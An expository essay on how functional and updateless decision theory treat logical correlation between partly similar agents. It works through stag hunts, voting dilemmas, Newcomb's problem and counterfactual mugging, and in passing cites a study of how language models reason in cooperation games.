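# Logical correlation between non-identical agents in functional and updateless decision theory

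## The stag hunt and the partner who is only partly like you

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. Philosophers have long disagreed over causal and evidential decision theory, which differ when an agent's choice correlates with something that the choice does not cause. Functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are newer proposals for such cases. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) first sketched UDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) set out FDT.

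Functional and updateless decision theory both treat a choice as the output of a computation. If the same computation runs in two places, its output determines what happens in both, so an agent who reasons this way will cooperate with an exact copy of itself even though neither can influence the other. But few partners are exact copies. Writers on the subject use "logical correlation" for any link between two programs' outputs in which neither causes the other, and they disagree about when two different programs have such a link and how strong it is. The stag hunt illustrates the disagreement.

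### The game

Rousseau described a party of men hunting a deer, each of whom must keep to his post, and remarked that any of them would run off after a hare that came within reach. Game theorists turned the story into the stag hunt. Two hunters choose at the same time, without communicating, between stag and hare. The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gave the game these payoffs:

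| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Agent hunts hare** | 3 | 3 |

The table shows the agent's payoffs, and the partner faces the same table. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are both equilibria, because neither hunter gains by switching alone. A hunter who deserts a successful stag hunt drops from 4 to 3, and one who switches to stag while the other hunts hare drops from 3 to 0. Both hunters prefer the stag equilibrium, so their interests don't conflict, but neither has assurance that the other will hunt stag.

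If an agent treats its partner's choice as independent of its own, and p is the probability that the partner hunts stag, then hunting stag is worth 4p and hunting hare is worth 3. Stag is therefore the better choice only if p is above 0.75. Skyrms points out that a cautious player who thinks the partner equally likely to do either will hunt hare, since stag is then worth only 2. For this reason, game theorists call hare the risk-dominant equilibrium.

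### Four theories and an exact copy

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal effects, and it treats its partner's choice as fixed because neither act causes that choice. So the agent uses the same p for both acts, and the 75% threshold applies even when the partner is an exact copy. A CDT agent who expects its copy to hunt hare will hunt hare too. The copy reasons identically, so each gets 3 and has predicted the other correctly. CDT rules out cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting yields more whatever the partner does, but it allows hunting stag here if the agent is confident enough in its partner. That confidence has to come from something other than the fact that they are copies.

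Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news to learn it had taken. It asks how likely its partner is to hunt stag given that it hunts stag itself. If the partner is an exact copy, the probability is 1, so hunting stag is worth 4, hunting hare is worth 3, and the agent hunts stag. This assumes the agent is not already certain it will hunt hare, since it cannot condition on an act to which it gives probability zero. The objection to EDT is that it gives weight to every correlation, whatever the source. In the standard example, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Abstaining would be evidence that the agent lacks the lesion, so the EDT agent abstains and gives up a pleasure for no benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some defenders have refined EDT to avoid this result, but they think the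 underlying weakness remains.

An agent that follows FDT asks which output of its decision function would be best if every system that computes the function gave the same output. Because an exact copy computes the same function, the agent compares a world in which both hunt stag with one in which both hunt hare, and chooses stag because its payoff is 4 rather than 3. In the smoking case the same agent smokes, because the lesion does not compute its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between systems that compute the same function "subjunctive dependence".

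In its later form, UDT has the agent choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation. The agent picks the policy that is best by its prior beliefs, those it held before observing anything, and then takes the action the policy assigns to what it actually observes. In Dai's original sketch, the agent treats the world as a program that calls the agent's own code, possibly in several places, and considers how the program would run if that code returned one answer rather than another. If the other hunter is a copy of the agent, the program calls the same code twice, and the agent again chooses between 4 and 3.

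Three of the four theories thus lead an agent to hunt stag with an exact copy, without trust in the ordinary sense. It needs no evidence about its partner's character or record, only the knowledge that the partner will make the same choice. The agent lacks that knowledge when the partner is different.

### A partner between copy and stranger

Suppose that with probability d, the dependence strength, the partner's choice follows the agent's, so that both hunt stag or both hunt hare. Otherwise the partner's choice is independent of the agent's, and the partner hunts stag with probability q, the base rate. The dependence strength is 1 for an exact copy and 0 for a complete stranger, in which case q is the p of the earlier calculation.

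If the agent hunts stag, the partner joins it in two ways. Either its choice follows the agent's, which has probability d, or it does not follow and the partner hunts stag anyway, which has probability (1 − d)q. Stag is therefore worth

4(d + (1 − d)q)

while hare is worth 3 whatever the partner does. The agent should hunt stag when the first figure is at least as large as the second, and for any q below 0.75 this works out as d ≥ (0.75 − q)/(1 − q).

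If the partner always hunts hare unless its choice follows the agent's (q = 0), stag is worth 4d, so d has to be at least 0.75 for stag to be worth as much as hare. If the partner is as likely to hunt stag as hare when its choice doesn't follow the agent's (q = 0.5), stag is worth 2 + 2d and a dependence of 0.5 is enough. Once q reaches 0.75, the agent needs no dependence to hunt stag. A CDT agent would also hunt stag with such a partner, so the theories agree.

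The base rate q alone can determine which option is better. At d = 0.6, stag is worth 2.4 if q = 0 and 3.2 if q = 0.5, so the agent should hunt hare in the first case and stag in the second, even though the hunters are equally alike in both. The base rate has no such effect in Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the prisoner's dilemma, where two cooperators get $1,000,000 each, two defectors get $1,000 each, and a lone defector gets $1,001,000 while the cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating is worth 1,000,000(d + (1 − d)q) and defecting is worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − d)q. The terms in q cancel, so the agent should cooperate whenever d is above 0.001. They do not cancel in the stag hunt, because a hare hunter gains nothing from a partner who hunts stag.

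A hunter trying to estimate q would find mixed evidence in Skyrms's survey. In the evolutionary models he describes, a population with random pairing and a little chance variation spends almost all its time hunting hare, which would suggest a low q for a partner drawn from it. But he also cites experiments in which people hunt stag despite the risk.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) give the closest published relative of this formula in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, which studies how language models play such games when told how similar they are to their partner. Their theory assumes that both players already follow some pattern of play, and that if one departs from it, the other departs in the same way with probability b and otherwise stays put. Setting b = 0 gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each player considers only its own departures, and b = 1 gives the reasoning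 appropriate to exact copies. With the payoffs above, if both hunters currently hunt hare, switching to stag is worth 4b, so hare stops being an equilibrium once b exceeds 0.75, as in the case q = 0. If both currently hunt stag, switching to hare brings 3 instead of 4 whatever the value of b, so stag is always an equilibrium. Staying put thus amounts to q = 0 in the first situation and q = 1 in the second. The theory takes the base rate from the status quo, which is reasonable where there is one but gives no base rate for two hunters who meet once.

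Kundu and colleagues also examined the reasoning the language models wrote out before choosing. Some of the models read the similarity score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice, which left open what the partner would do otherwise. Most often they assumed that it would play its independent rational strategy, and in a few cases that it would do the opposite of whatever they did. The first assumption determines what the partner would otherwise do in the prisoner's dilemma, where the independent rational strategy is to defect, but not in the stag hunt, where a rational hunter choosing independently might hunt either animal. In the stag hunt, the second assumption gives the same answer as q = 0, because a stag hunter whose partner does the opposite gets nothing.

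Decision theories differ in what they count toward d, and the arithmetic does not favour any of them. A CDT agent sets d to zero for any partner it cannot causally affect. An EDT agent counts every correlation that remains after it has taken its own evidence into account. An FDT or UDT agent counts only what depends on its own computation, and it is not obvious what that includes when the partner runs different code.

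### Why d is hard to fix

Two agents can be "the same" in more than one sense. Here, a program is the complete procedure that turns an agent's inputs into a choice, including its code and its stored beliefs and goals. A function is only the mapping from inputs to outputs, so many programs can compute the same function. For example, one program might add the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both return 5,050. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators of different design on opposite sides of the globe, which must agree on a sum if both work properly. Dai's sketch also covers a second program that shares no code with the agent's but always returns the same answer. So d can equal 1 even if the partner is not an exact copy of the agent.

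Dai also mentioned a program that returns the same output as the agent's on only some inputs. In this simplest case of a partly similar partner, what matters is whether the two programs agree on the stag hunt. Programs can also overlap partially in how they work. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theoretical paper on learning agents that count themselves as part of the world they predict, extends the case of identical copies to agents whose policies share subroutines and to agents who have separately arrived at similar solutions to similar problems. For example, two hunters might use the same routine to estimate risk but different routines to weigh it. Neither description includes a numerical measure of similarity.

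If both hunters are deterministic programs, the partner's code and inputs already fix its choice, so a d of 0.6 must express the agent's logical uncertainty, meaning its uncertainty about a fact that logic has settled. A person who has not worked out the millionth digit of pi can sensibly give a 50% probability that it is odd, although the digit was never a matter of chance. An agent may be in the same position towards its partner's choice even with the partner's full code, if it has no time to run it. Dai needed probabilities of this sort for UDT but had no theory of them, so he assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that would supply them and listed the problem as open.

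FDT also needs counterpossibles, which are conditionals whose "if" part is logically impossible. A simple example is "if 6288 + 1048 made 7000, this calculator would show 7000." Suppose the agent's function returns stag. It does so by logical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 makes 7336, yet to weigh its options the agent must ask what would happen if that function returned hare. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such conditionals exists and call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. In FDT's defense, they argue that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions, and that people are fairly good at thinking about how others predict them.

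The counterpossible gives little trouble when the partner is an exact copy, because whatever the agent supposes about its function applies to both hunters. If the partner runs a different program, an agent that imagines its own function returning hare must also decide what to imagine about the partner's choice. It could hold that choice fixed, since another function produces it, or change it too, since most of the reasoning behind the two choices is the same.

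Yudkowsky and Soares write that if a predictor's model of the agent is imperfect, the dependence weakens but does not disappear, just as one calculator's display is good but imperfect evidence about another's when a cosmic ray might have struck the circuitry. This covers two attempts to compute the same function, either of which may go wrong, but it does not obviously cover a partner who computes a somewhat different function without error. Their formula for FDT takes a map of the dependencies as an input, and they describe working out such a map from observation as "perhaps the largest open problem" in the theory. A hunter who knows d and q can work out what to do with simple arithmetic, but it is unclear what determines d when two programs overlap only in part.

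## Functional decision theory: dependence through a shared function

FDT bases its account of dependence strength on subjunctive dependence. Strictly, two systems that compute the same function both depend on that function, not on each other, so an FDT agent who hunts stag with a copy does not believe that it causes the copy's action. For ease of exposition, Yudkowsky and Soares treat a function as something its implementations depend on, but they take no position on what sort of thing a function is.

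### Calculators, sums and colours

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on different sides of the universe, one made by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. Both should show 7336 for 6288 + 1048. A common cause might explain why two calculators on Earth agree, since they share a long history, but it would be a poor explanation here. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two species could likewise arrive independently at the same decision theory. If so, a hunter's choice can depend on the same function as the choice of a partner with whom the hunter has no common history.

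Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe writes down whatever a calculator shows, her note depends causally on the calculator. It also depends on it subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that mere statistical correlation does not entail subjunctive dependence. Suppose the calculator in Paris is pink and so, by chance, is one in Tokyo. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The same applies to hunters in a valley where most people happen to hunt hare, some because their knees are bad and others because they dislike venison. An EDT agent from the valley might treat its own choice of hare as evidence that its partner will choose hare. An FDT agent would give the pattern no weight when comparing its options, because no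 shared computation produces it.

The colour test depends on what one imagines changing. If a cosmic ray makes the Paris calculator show 3159, the Tokyo calculator still shows 7336, just as it would have stayed pink. The Tokyo display changes only if one imagines the sum coming out differently. A CDT agent imagines its own act changing while everything the act does not cause stays the same, as in the cosmic ray case. An FDT agent imagines its function returning a different output, which changes the act of every agent that computes the function.

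This supposition is a counterpossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider a way to avoid it. An agent could instead ask what would happen if it used a different decision function, which is at least possible. But a predictor or a copy follows the agent's actual function. To preserve the match, the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function predicts as if that function behaved like the substitute, which brings back the impossible supposition.

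### The case for counting the dependence

The main argument for FDT is that agents who ignore such dependence do predictably badly. The clearest example is in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), which takes it from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death tells an agent that he is coming for it tomorrow. He has already chosen Damascus or Aleppo by predicting, without error, where the agent will be, and the agent dies if they are in the same city. The agent values its life at $1,000. Someone offers to sell it, for $1, a truly random coin that even Death cannot predict. If the agent chooses its city by flipping the coin, it has a 50% chance of living, and otherwise it has none.

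A CDT agent declines the coin because it treats Death's location as fixed while varying its own. The better of staying and fleeing therefore always looks worth at least $500, while the coin looks worth $499. An FDT agent reasons that Death predicts by running a copy or near copy of the agent's own procedure, so Death will be wherever that procedure sends the agent. It therefore pays the dollar for the coin. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge that another version of CDT might buy the coin, and they offer another case in which every standard version is meant to fail.

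An EDT agent buys the coin as well. A case of blackmail separates FDT from EDT. A rumour says that the agent's house has termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either the house is sound and the agent will pay, or the house has termites and the agent will not pay. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is proof of a sound house, even though the payment has no effect on whether there are termites. An FDT agent refuses, because its function affects whether the letter arrives but not whether the house has termites.

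### The procedure

To work out what changes with an agent's function, Yudkowsky and Soares borrow the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if changing the first would change the second. Pearl's "do" operation sets one node to a chosen value, recomputes everything downstream of it and leaves the rest alone. A CDT agent performs this operation on the node for its act. An FDT agent performs it on a node for the output of its decision function, and picks the action a that maximizes

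E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here V is the value of the outcome, P is the agent's probabilities, G is the graph and x is what the agent has observed. The expression FDT(P, G, x) inside the brackets names a node in the agent's own model, so the model contains a variable for the agent's own output. This is harmless, because an agent can have a variable for its output without yet knowing the value. (They prefer a version that chooses policies instead of acts, and think the difference matters only in some dilemmas with several agents.)

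Newcomb's problem, the best-known test case in this literature, illustrates the method. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. In a CDT agent's graph, no arrow runs from its act to the prediction, so its choice doesn't change the chance that the closed box is full. Taking both boxes always brings $1,000 more, so it takes both. In an FDT agent's graph, arrows run from the function to both the act and the prediction. If the agent sets the function to "one box", the closed box is 99% likely to be full and the expected payoff is $990,000. If it sets the function to "both boxes", that chance drops to 1% and the expected payoff is $11,000, so it takes one box.

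### A partner who errs

This model represents the predictor's 1% of mistakes as a separate source of error that the function does not influence. A stag hunter can represent a partly similar partner in the same way. Suppose the partner is a copy that errs with probability e, doing the opposite of what the shared function returns. The graph then has a node for the function, with arrows to both hunters' choices, and a node for error, with an arrow only to the partner's choice.

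If the agent sets the function to stag, it hunts stag and so does its partner, unless the partner errs, so stag has an expected value of 4(1 − e). If the agent sets the function to hare, it gets 3 whether or not the partner errs. Stag is therefore at least as good as hare when e is at most 25%. Its expected value is 3.6 with a partner that errs one time in ten and about 2.7 with one that errs one time in three.

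This partner is a special case of the one described by d and q. A copy that does the opposite with probability e behaves exactly like one that follows the agent with probability 1 − 2e and otherwise tosses a fair coin, so d = 1 − 2e and q = 0.5. At e = 0.25, d is 0.5, which is the threshold found earlier for q = 0.5.

The claim that imperfect copying weakens the interdependence without removing it is therefore true, but the remaining interdependence may be too weak to justify hunting stag. At e = 0.3 the partner's choice still tracks the agent's, yet the agent should hunt hare. In Newcomb's problem the agent should take one box as long as the predictor errs less than 49.95% of the time, because the guaranteed $1,000 is small compared with the million. Hare is worth three quarters as much as stag, which leaves much less room for error. The agent can tolerate errors up to half the time if a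 partner who errs tosses a coin instead of doing the opposite, because hunting stag is then worth 4(1 − e/2).

The agent may also fail to do what its function returns. In a case from Soares and Levinstein, an agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies their nerves but makes their hands shake, so anyone who has it and shoots will miss. A miss is worth −30, a hit 10 and not shooting 0. With probability y, the agent acts on a hard-wired impulse whatever its decision function returns, and otherwise it does what the function returns. The FDT agent ignores the impulsive cases because its output doesn't affect them. In the rest, shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so choosing to shoot adds 2(1 − y) in expected value, and the agent shoots. A larger y shrinks this advantage but doesn't reverse it.

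This result carries over to the stag hunt, though only for the agent's own lapses. Suppose that both hunters run the shared function, and that the agent lapses into hunting hare with probability v and the partner, independently, with probability w. If the function returns hare, the agent gets 3. If it returns stag, the agent gets 3 when it lapses and 4(1 − w) on average when it does not. Returning stag therefore adds

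(1 − v)(4(1 − w) − 3)

The agent's own lapses shrink this figure without changing its sign, but the partner's lapses change its sign when w exceeds 0.25. An FDT agent can therefore ignore any of its own behaviour that the function does not govern, but not such behaviour by its partner.

### A partner with different beliefs

A partner who makes mistakes is still computing the agent's function. A partner with different beliefs or goals is harder to represent, because the function node's name includes the agent's probabilities P, its graph G and its observation x. If two hunters both follow FDT exactly but start from different beliefs, they apply the same rule to different inputs. Their computations are then separate nodes, and the graph has to specify whether setting one changes the other.

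Yudkowsky and Soares keep such nodes apart in their treatment of the smoking case. The lesion gives people a liking for smoking, so an agent who cannot tell whether it has the lesion may be running FDT with a taste for smoking or FDT with a slight distaste for it. When it supposes that the version with the taste returns "smoke", the version with the distaste keeps whatever probability of smoking it had before. This doesn't affect the agent's choice, because that probability adds the same amount to both options. In the stag hunt, keeping the nodes apart could change the choice. An agent who gave a partner with slightly different beliefs a separate node, and drew no arrow to it, would have d = 0 with that partner. Like any CDT agent, it would need to be 75% confident that the partner hunts stag before doing so itself.

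The formula does not require this, since G may contain an arrow between two function nodes. But the definition of subjunctive dependence gives no reason to draw one, because it covers only systems that compute the same function. Some later statements of the theory are looser. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), the agent updates its beliefs about the outputs of all decision functions correlated with its own, and about whatever those functions control. This would include the partner with slightly different beliefs, but it raises the question of which correlations count, since the pink calculator example was meant to show that some do not.

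### Ten voters

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the theory to groups with a voting dilemma. An agent can pay $1,000 to enter a voting booth, and it receives $1,000,000 if it and nine others all choose to vote. If the ten have common knowledge that they all follow CDT, none of them votes unless each is already convinced that the other nine will. If all ten follow FDT, each recognizes that their decisions are not independent. When their shared decision function returns "vote", all ten vote and each ends up $999,000 ahead, so each votes, even without any altruism.

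This is a stag hunt with ten players. Everyone does best if all ten vote, a lone voter loses $1,000, and staying at home is safe. But voting has the higher expected payoff once the chance that the other nine all vote exceeds 0.1%, whereas hunting stag in the two-player game requires a 75% chance.

Now suppose that only 9 − k of the others share the agent's function and vote if the agent does. The other k vote independently, each with probability q. Voting is then worth 1,000,000q^k − 1,000, which is positive when q^k is above 0.001. For comparison, the right-hand column gives the same calculation for ten hunters who must all be present to catch the stag and who each get 4 for stag, 3 for hare and 0 for a failed hunt.

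| Independent members (k) | Voting pays if q exceeds | Stag pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any value | any value |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| 9 | 0.46 | 0.97 |

With nine independent members, the agent shares its function with nobody, so a CDT agent would get the same values as in the bottom row. A shared function helps much more in the voting dilemma than in the ten-player stag hunt. In the voting dilemma, an agent that shares its function with six others needs only a 10% chance of a vote from each of the remaining three, instead of 46% from each of nine. In the stag hunt, three independent players who each hunt stag 90% of the time are enough to make hare the better choice, even if the other six are exact copies of the agent.

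The table also assumes that the independent members are independent of one another. If three of them share a function of their own and always vote the same way, they count as a single member, and a 0.1% chance that they vote is enough. An agent therefore benefits from knowing how similar the others are to each other, even when none of them is similar to it.

Errors by the copies have much the same effect as independent members. If all nine others compute the agent's function but each fails to vote a quarter of the time, all nine vote about 7.5% of the time, which still makes voting worth about $74,000. Ten hunters with the payoffs used here could tolerate a failure rate of only about 3% each.

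Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about a single person over time. An agent values getting fit, which takes a few dozen gym visits, at $1,000,000 and skipping a visit at $1,000. A CDT agent always skips, because today's visit is neither necessary nor sufficient for its later selves to go. An FDT agent goes, reasoning that next week's decision will match today's if there are "no relevant differences" between them. But next week the agent will have other memories and perhaps sore legs, and strictly speaking it will be applying FDT to a different observation. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently regard these differences as irrelevant, but they give no rule for telling which differences are relevant.

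### The agent as a longer calculation

One way to supply such a rule is to distinguish an agent from its decision algorithm and require only the algorithm to match. Nate Soares takes this view in *notes on can you control the past*, his comments on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He argues that rational cooperation requires a second instance of the decision algorithm, which is much smaller than a whole mind. A complete copy of a person would draw the same picture on a whiteboard if asked to draw anything at all. Humans don't have such copies, but creatures that make the same choice in a simple, limited problem are much easier to find.

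He compares the agent to a longer calculation that contains the algorithm as a step. One person uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the result. Later, another person uses a different calculator to check whether 1331 is prime, which includes dividing it by 7. Both calculations depend on the result of that division, but it would be odd to say that the check for primeness caused the bet. An agent with all its memories and quirks is like the check for primeness, and its simple reasoning about what to do is like the division by 7.

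Soares applies this to an imagined game between himself and Carlsmith that turns out, after some arithmetic, to be a stag hunt. Both recognize the game, do the same utility calculation with a little reasoning about the other player, and reach the same conclusion. That calculation determines both choices, though neither man controls the other. If each instead had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with a bonus for drawing the same thing, they would probably fail to match, because each man's choice would depend on details about him that the other doesn't share.

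On this account, only differences that feed into the choice break the dependence. Two hunters may differ in language, upbringing and taste in food and still have a dependence strength close to 1, provided that none of this enters their reasoning about stag and hare. How an agent chooses to think also affects the dependence. Soares says that one can let one's whole self into a decision, or keep it out by reducing the problem to something simple and abstract. A hunter who wants the stag therefore seems to have a reason to use the simplest calculation available, since more partners are likely to share it. Soares also says that people still undecided about Newcomb's problem use messy procedures, which are sensitive to their personality and to the arguments they have just heard. The dependence between two such people would then be weaker than between two people who have settled on a theory.

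The weak point is the "bit of reasoning about the other player". The arithmetic that the hunters share gives them a payoff table with two equilibria but does not determine which one to play. One hunter may go for the better equilibrium while the other, just as competent, goes for the safer one. For their choices to coincide, they must also share the next step, in which each concludes that the other is running the same calculation and that stag is therefore available. That step relies on a belief about the partner, and two people are likely to differ on that. Critics of FDT also raise a more basic doubt about whether there is any fact as to which algorithm a person contains.

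### What the theory still needs

The procedure takes its graph as given, and how to infer one from observation is an open problem. Pearl's account covers only causal arrows, and Yudkowsky and Soares are not sure that his framework can satisfactorily handle the other kinds of subjunctive dependence. Some functional decision theorists hope to do without the graph by conditioning directly on logical facts, as an EDT agent conditions on its act. That would require a definition of probability given a logical falsehood, such as the statement that a function returned hare when it in fact returns stag, and no such definition exists. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein discuss two formal approaches, one based on graphical models and the other on proof search.

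Soares and Levinstein say that a full specification of FDT needs a theory of counterpossibles and a notion of similarity between distinct but related algorithms. If a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent, they argue that the two outputs "should still counterfactually covary". Soares and Levinstein have no full theory of when this happens or how strongly, and they leave the matter to future work.

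They can do so because it is clear what depends on what in every case they discuss. Death is a perfect predictor by stipulation, and the description of the case effectively states that he runs the agent's procedure. A hunter who meets a stranger has no such description. It may know that the stranger has read the same books on decision theory, or comes from the same workshop with a few parts changed, but FDT as it stands has no method for turning that knowledge into an arrow on the graph or a value for e.

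## Updateless decision theory: one policy for both players' positions

In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula, the agent's observation is part of the name of its function node, so two hunters who see different things occupy different nodes. Even exact copies have this problem if one stands at the north end of the valley, the other stands at the south end, and each knows where it is. Wei Dai found a similar problem in his own theory, and in February 2010 he proposed the fix that gave UDT its later form, in which the agent chooses a whole policy.

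### Choosing one act at a time

*Towards a New Decision Theory* presents Dai's first version of the theory, now called UDT 1.0. The agent receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data. For that input only, it considers how the world would run if its code returned each possible output, and it returns the output Y with the highest expected utility. It never deletes the possibilities that X rules out. Those that depend on its output count at their prior probability, and it can ignore the rest because they add the same amount to every option's expected utility.

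Dai illustrates this with counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent who updates on seeing heads keeps its $100, because it can no longer get the $10,000. A UDT agent still gives the tails case a probability of one half. If the predictor is accurate, a policy of paying costs $50 on average and brings in $5,000, so the UDT agent pays.

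UDT 1.0 therefore gives weight to positions other than the agent's own, but it chooses an output only for the agent's own position. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and they pay nothing if the two answers differ. The best plan is to ask for $20 whichever way the coin lands. But suppose the agent sees heads and believes that its counterpart on tails will ask for $20 with probability r, regardless of its own choice. Then asking for $20 has an expected value of 20r and asking for $10 has an expected value of 10(1 − r), so the agent asks for $10 if r is below one third. Its counterpart may reason the same way, and then both ask for $10, as each thought the other probably would.

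Both instances run the same code, but their answers need not be fully dependent, because a program can return different outputs on different inputs. If it returns "$20" on heads, it does not follow that it returns "$20" on tails. If the counterpart follows the agent's choice with probability d and otherwise asks for $10, the agent should ask for $20 only if d is at least 0.5. Dai had assumed that agents who accounted for such correlations would arrive at the best overall plan without having to look for it.

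In the even harder example that changed his mind, one copy of an agent sees the number 1 and another sees the number 2. Each must choose A or B, and they win only if they choose differently. Dependence between their choices is harmful here, because a copy that expects the other to choose as it does expects to lose whichever letter it picks. In *SSA and game theory*, Dai (2002) had already remarked that copies of one person need game theory when their decisions interact, even if they have the same preferences.

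UDT 1.0 has a possible defence, because Dai left open how the agent's "mathematical intuition" forms its beliefs about what follows from each output. If the copy that sees 1 believes that the other will choose B, and the copy that sees 2 believes that the other will choose A, each chooses its best output and they win. One can reach such beliefs without building in the right answer, by requiring that the agent be certain what each output would lead to, and that its beliefs be correct both as things are and if one copy had returned the other letter. In Dai's game only winning beliefs meet these requirements, but two sets of beliefs do, one leading to A and B and the other to B and A, and nothing in the game favours either. Critics replied that mathematical intuition should be a general procedure, and that no such procedure would have grounds for certainty about the other copy.

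### Choosing the whole policy

Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, avoids the need for such beliefs. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives an exact statement. Let f be a mapping that assigns an output to every input the agent might receive. Let E be an outcome, meaning one possible history of all the programs the agent cares about, and let U(E) be its utility. M(f, E) is the probability, according to the agent's mathematical intuition, that E would happen if the agent implemented f. The agent gives each mapping the score

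EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E)

where the sum runs over all outcomes E. It finds the mapping f* with the highest score and, on receiving input X, returns f*(X). In UDT 1.0 the corresponding sum uses M(X, Y, E), the probability of E if the agent returns the single output Y on the single input X.

The calculation of f* uses no input, so two instances that will receive different inputs still compute the same mapping. Each then uses its input only to look up its own action in that mapping. In the coin example there are four mappings. Asking for $20 on both sides scores 20, asking for $10 on both sides scores 10, and the two mixed mappings score 0, so both instances ask for $20. In Dai's game of letters, two mappings tie for the highest score. The copies need a tie-breaking rule, such as alphabetical order, and they share one because they run the same program.

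Vladimir Slepnev, another contributor to the theory, uses two games to distinguish this correction from the problem of choosing between equilibria. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with buttons numbered 1 and 2. In one game, they both win $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing otherwise. If they run the same program and receive the same input, UDT 1.0 is enough, because both press the same button and the agent only has to compare $100 with $200.

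In the other game, the experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. If both obey, both win $500. If only one obeys, both win $100, and if neither does, they win nothing. A UDT 1.0 agent that hears "button 1" considers what happens if every instance that hears "button 1" presses it. This doesn't determine the payoff, because the other player may have heard "button 2". A UDT 1.1 agent evaluates the policy of obeying any instruction, finds that this policy yields $500, and obeys.

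The failure in the second game applies only to an agent that acts on what it can prove, the kind Slepnev has in mind. An agent that works with probabilities would obey under UDT 1.0 as well, since obeying brings at least $100 whatever the other player does and disobeying brings at most $100. The coin example is a stronger objection to UDT 1.0, because even an agent with reasonable-looking probabilities can reach the worse answer.

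Scoring whole policies takes a lot of computation. An agent that acts ten times, choosing between two actions each time and seeing one of two observations between acts, has 1,023 positions to plan for and so 2^1023 possible policies, a number with 308 digits. Any real agent would have to cut the search short, and two agents that did so in different ways might settle on different policies even if they agreed on everything else.

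### Does a single agent need policies?

In Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT, the agent chooses an act rather than a policy. They state their preference for policies only in a footnote, which limits the difference to "certain multi-agent dilemmas". In the online discussion *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, one participant called the formula a downgrade from UDT 1.1 and said that choosing policies matters for single agents too. Soares, whose replies another participant relayed, answered that every case he knew of that required choosing policies involved some sort of coordination between several agents. He added that much of what people used to credit to policy selection, such as FDT's refusal of blackmail, comes from not updating on observations.

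A participant then offered a case with one agent and one predictor. The agent will learn whether some logical fact, which it thinks 50% likely, is true, and will then take action 0 or action 1. The predictor knows the agent's source code but not the fact. It predicts the probability p that the agent takes action 1 if the fact is false, and the probability p′ that it does so if the fact is true. The agent's utility depends only on these predictions:

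p − 100(p − p′)²

The best policy is to take action 1 in both cases, which gives a utility of 1. An agent that expects to take action 0 in both cases gets 0. Switching to action 1 in only one case would lower its utility to −99 or −100, so an agent that considers changing one case at a time doesn't switch. It has to change both parts of its policy at once to do better.

One participant argued that coordination, amnesia and prediction all raise the same problems. In the coordination version, one person wakes in a red room and another in a blue room, and each gets $100 if they press different buttons. In the amnesia version, one person wakes in the red room on one day and the blue room on the next, with no memory of the first day. In the prediction version, one person wakes in one of the rooms and a predictor works out which button they would have pressed in the other. In all three, the winning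 policy is to press A in the red room and B in the blue room, or the reverse.

The amnesiac is one person, so the correction matters outside games with several people. But Soares's "some sort of" coordination could cover an amnesiac's two days, or an agent and a predictor's model of it, and the dispute then depends on what counts as an agent. Another participant pointed out that the footnote endorses the policy version, so the two sides agree on which version is better and differ over how much the omission matters.

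Dai and Soares also differ over how to work out the consequences of a choice. In the same discussion, Soares recalled that Dai prefers a form of evidential conditioning under logical uncertainty over FDT's causal-style graphs.

### A hunt with unequal shares

In the ordinary stag hunt, both copies prefer the same outcome, which makes it hard to see everything a shared program contributes. Suppose instead that one hunter is large and the other small. A successful stag hunt gives the large hunter 6 and the small one 2.5. Hunting hare still gives either hunter 3, and hunting stag alone still gives nothing. The small hunter now does better hunting hare whatever its partner does.

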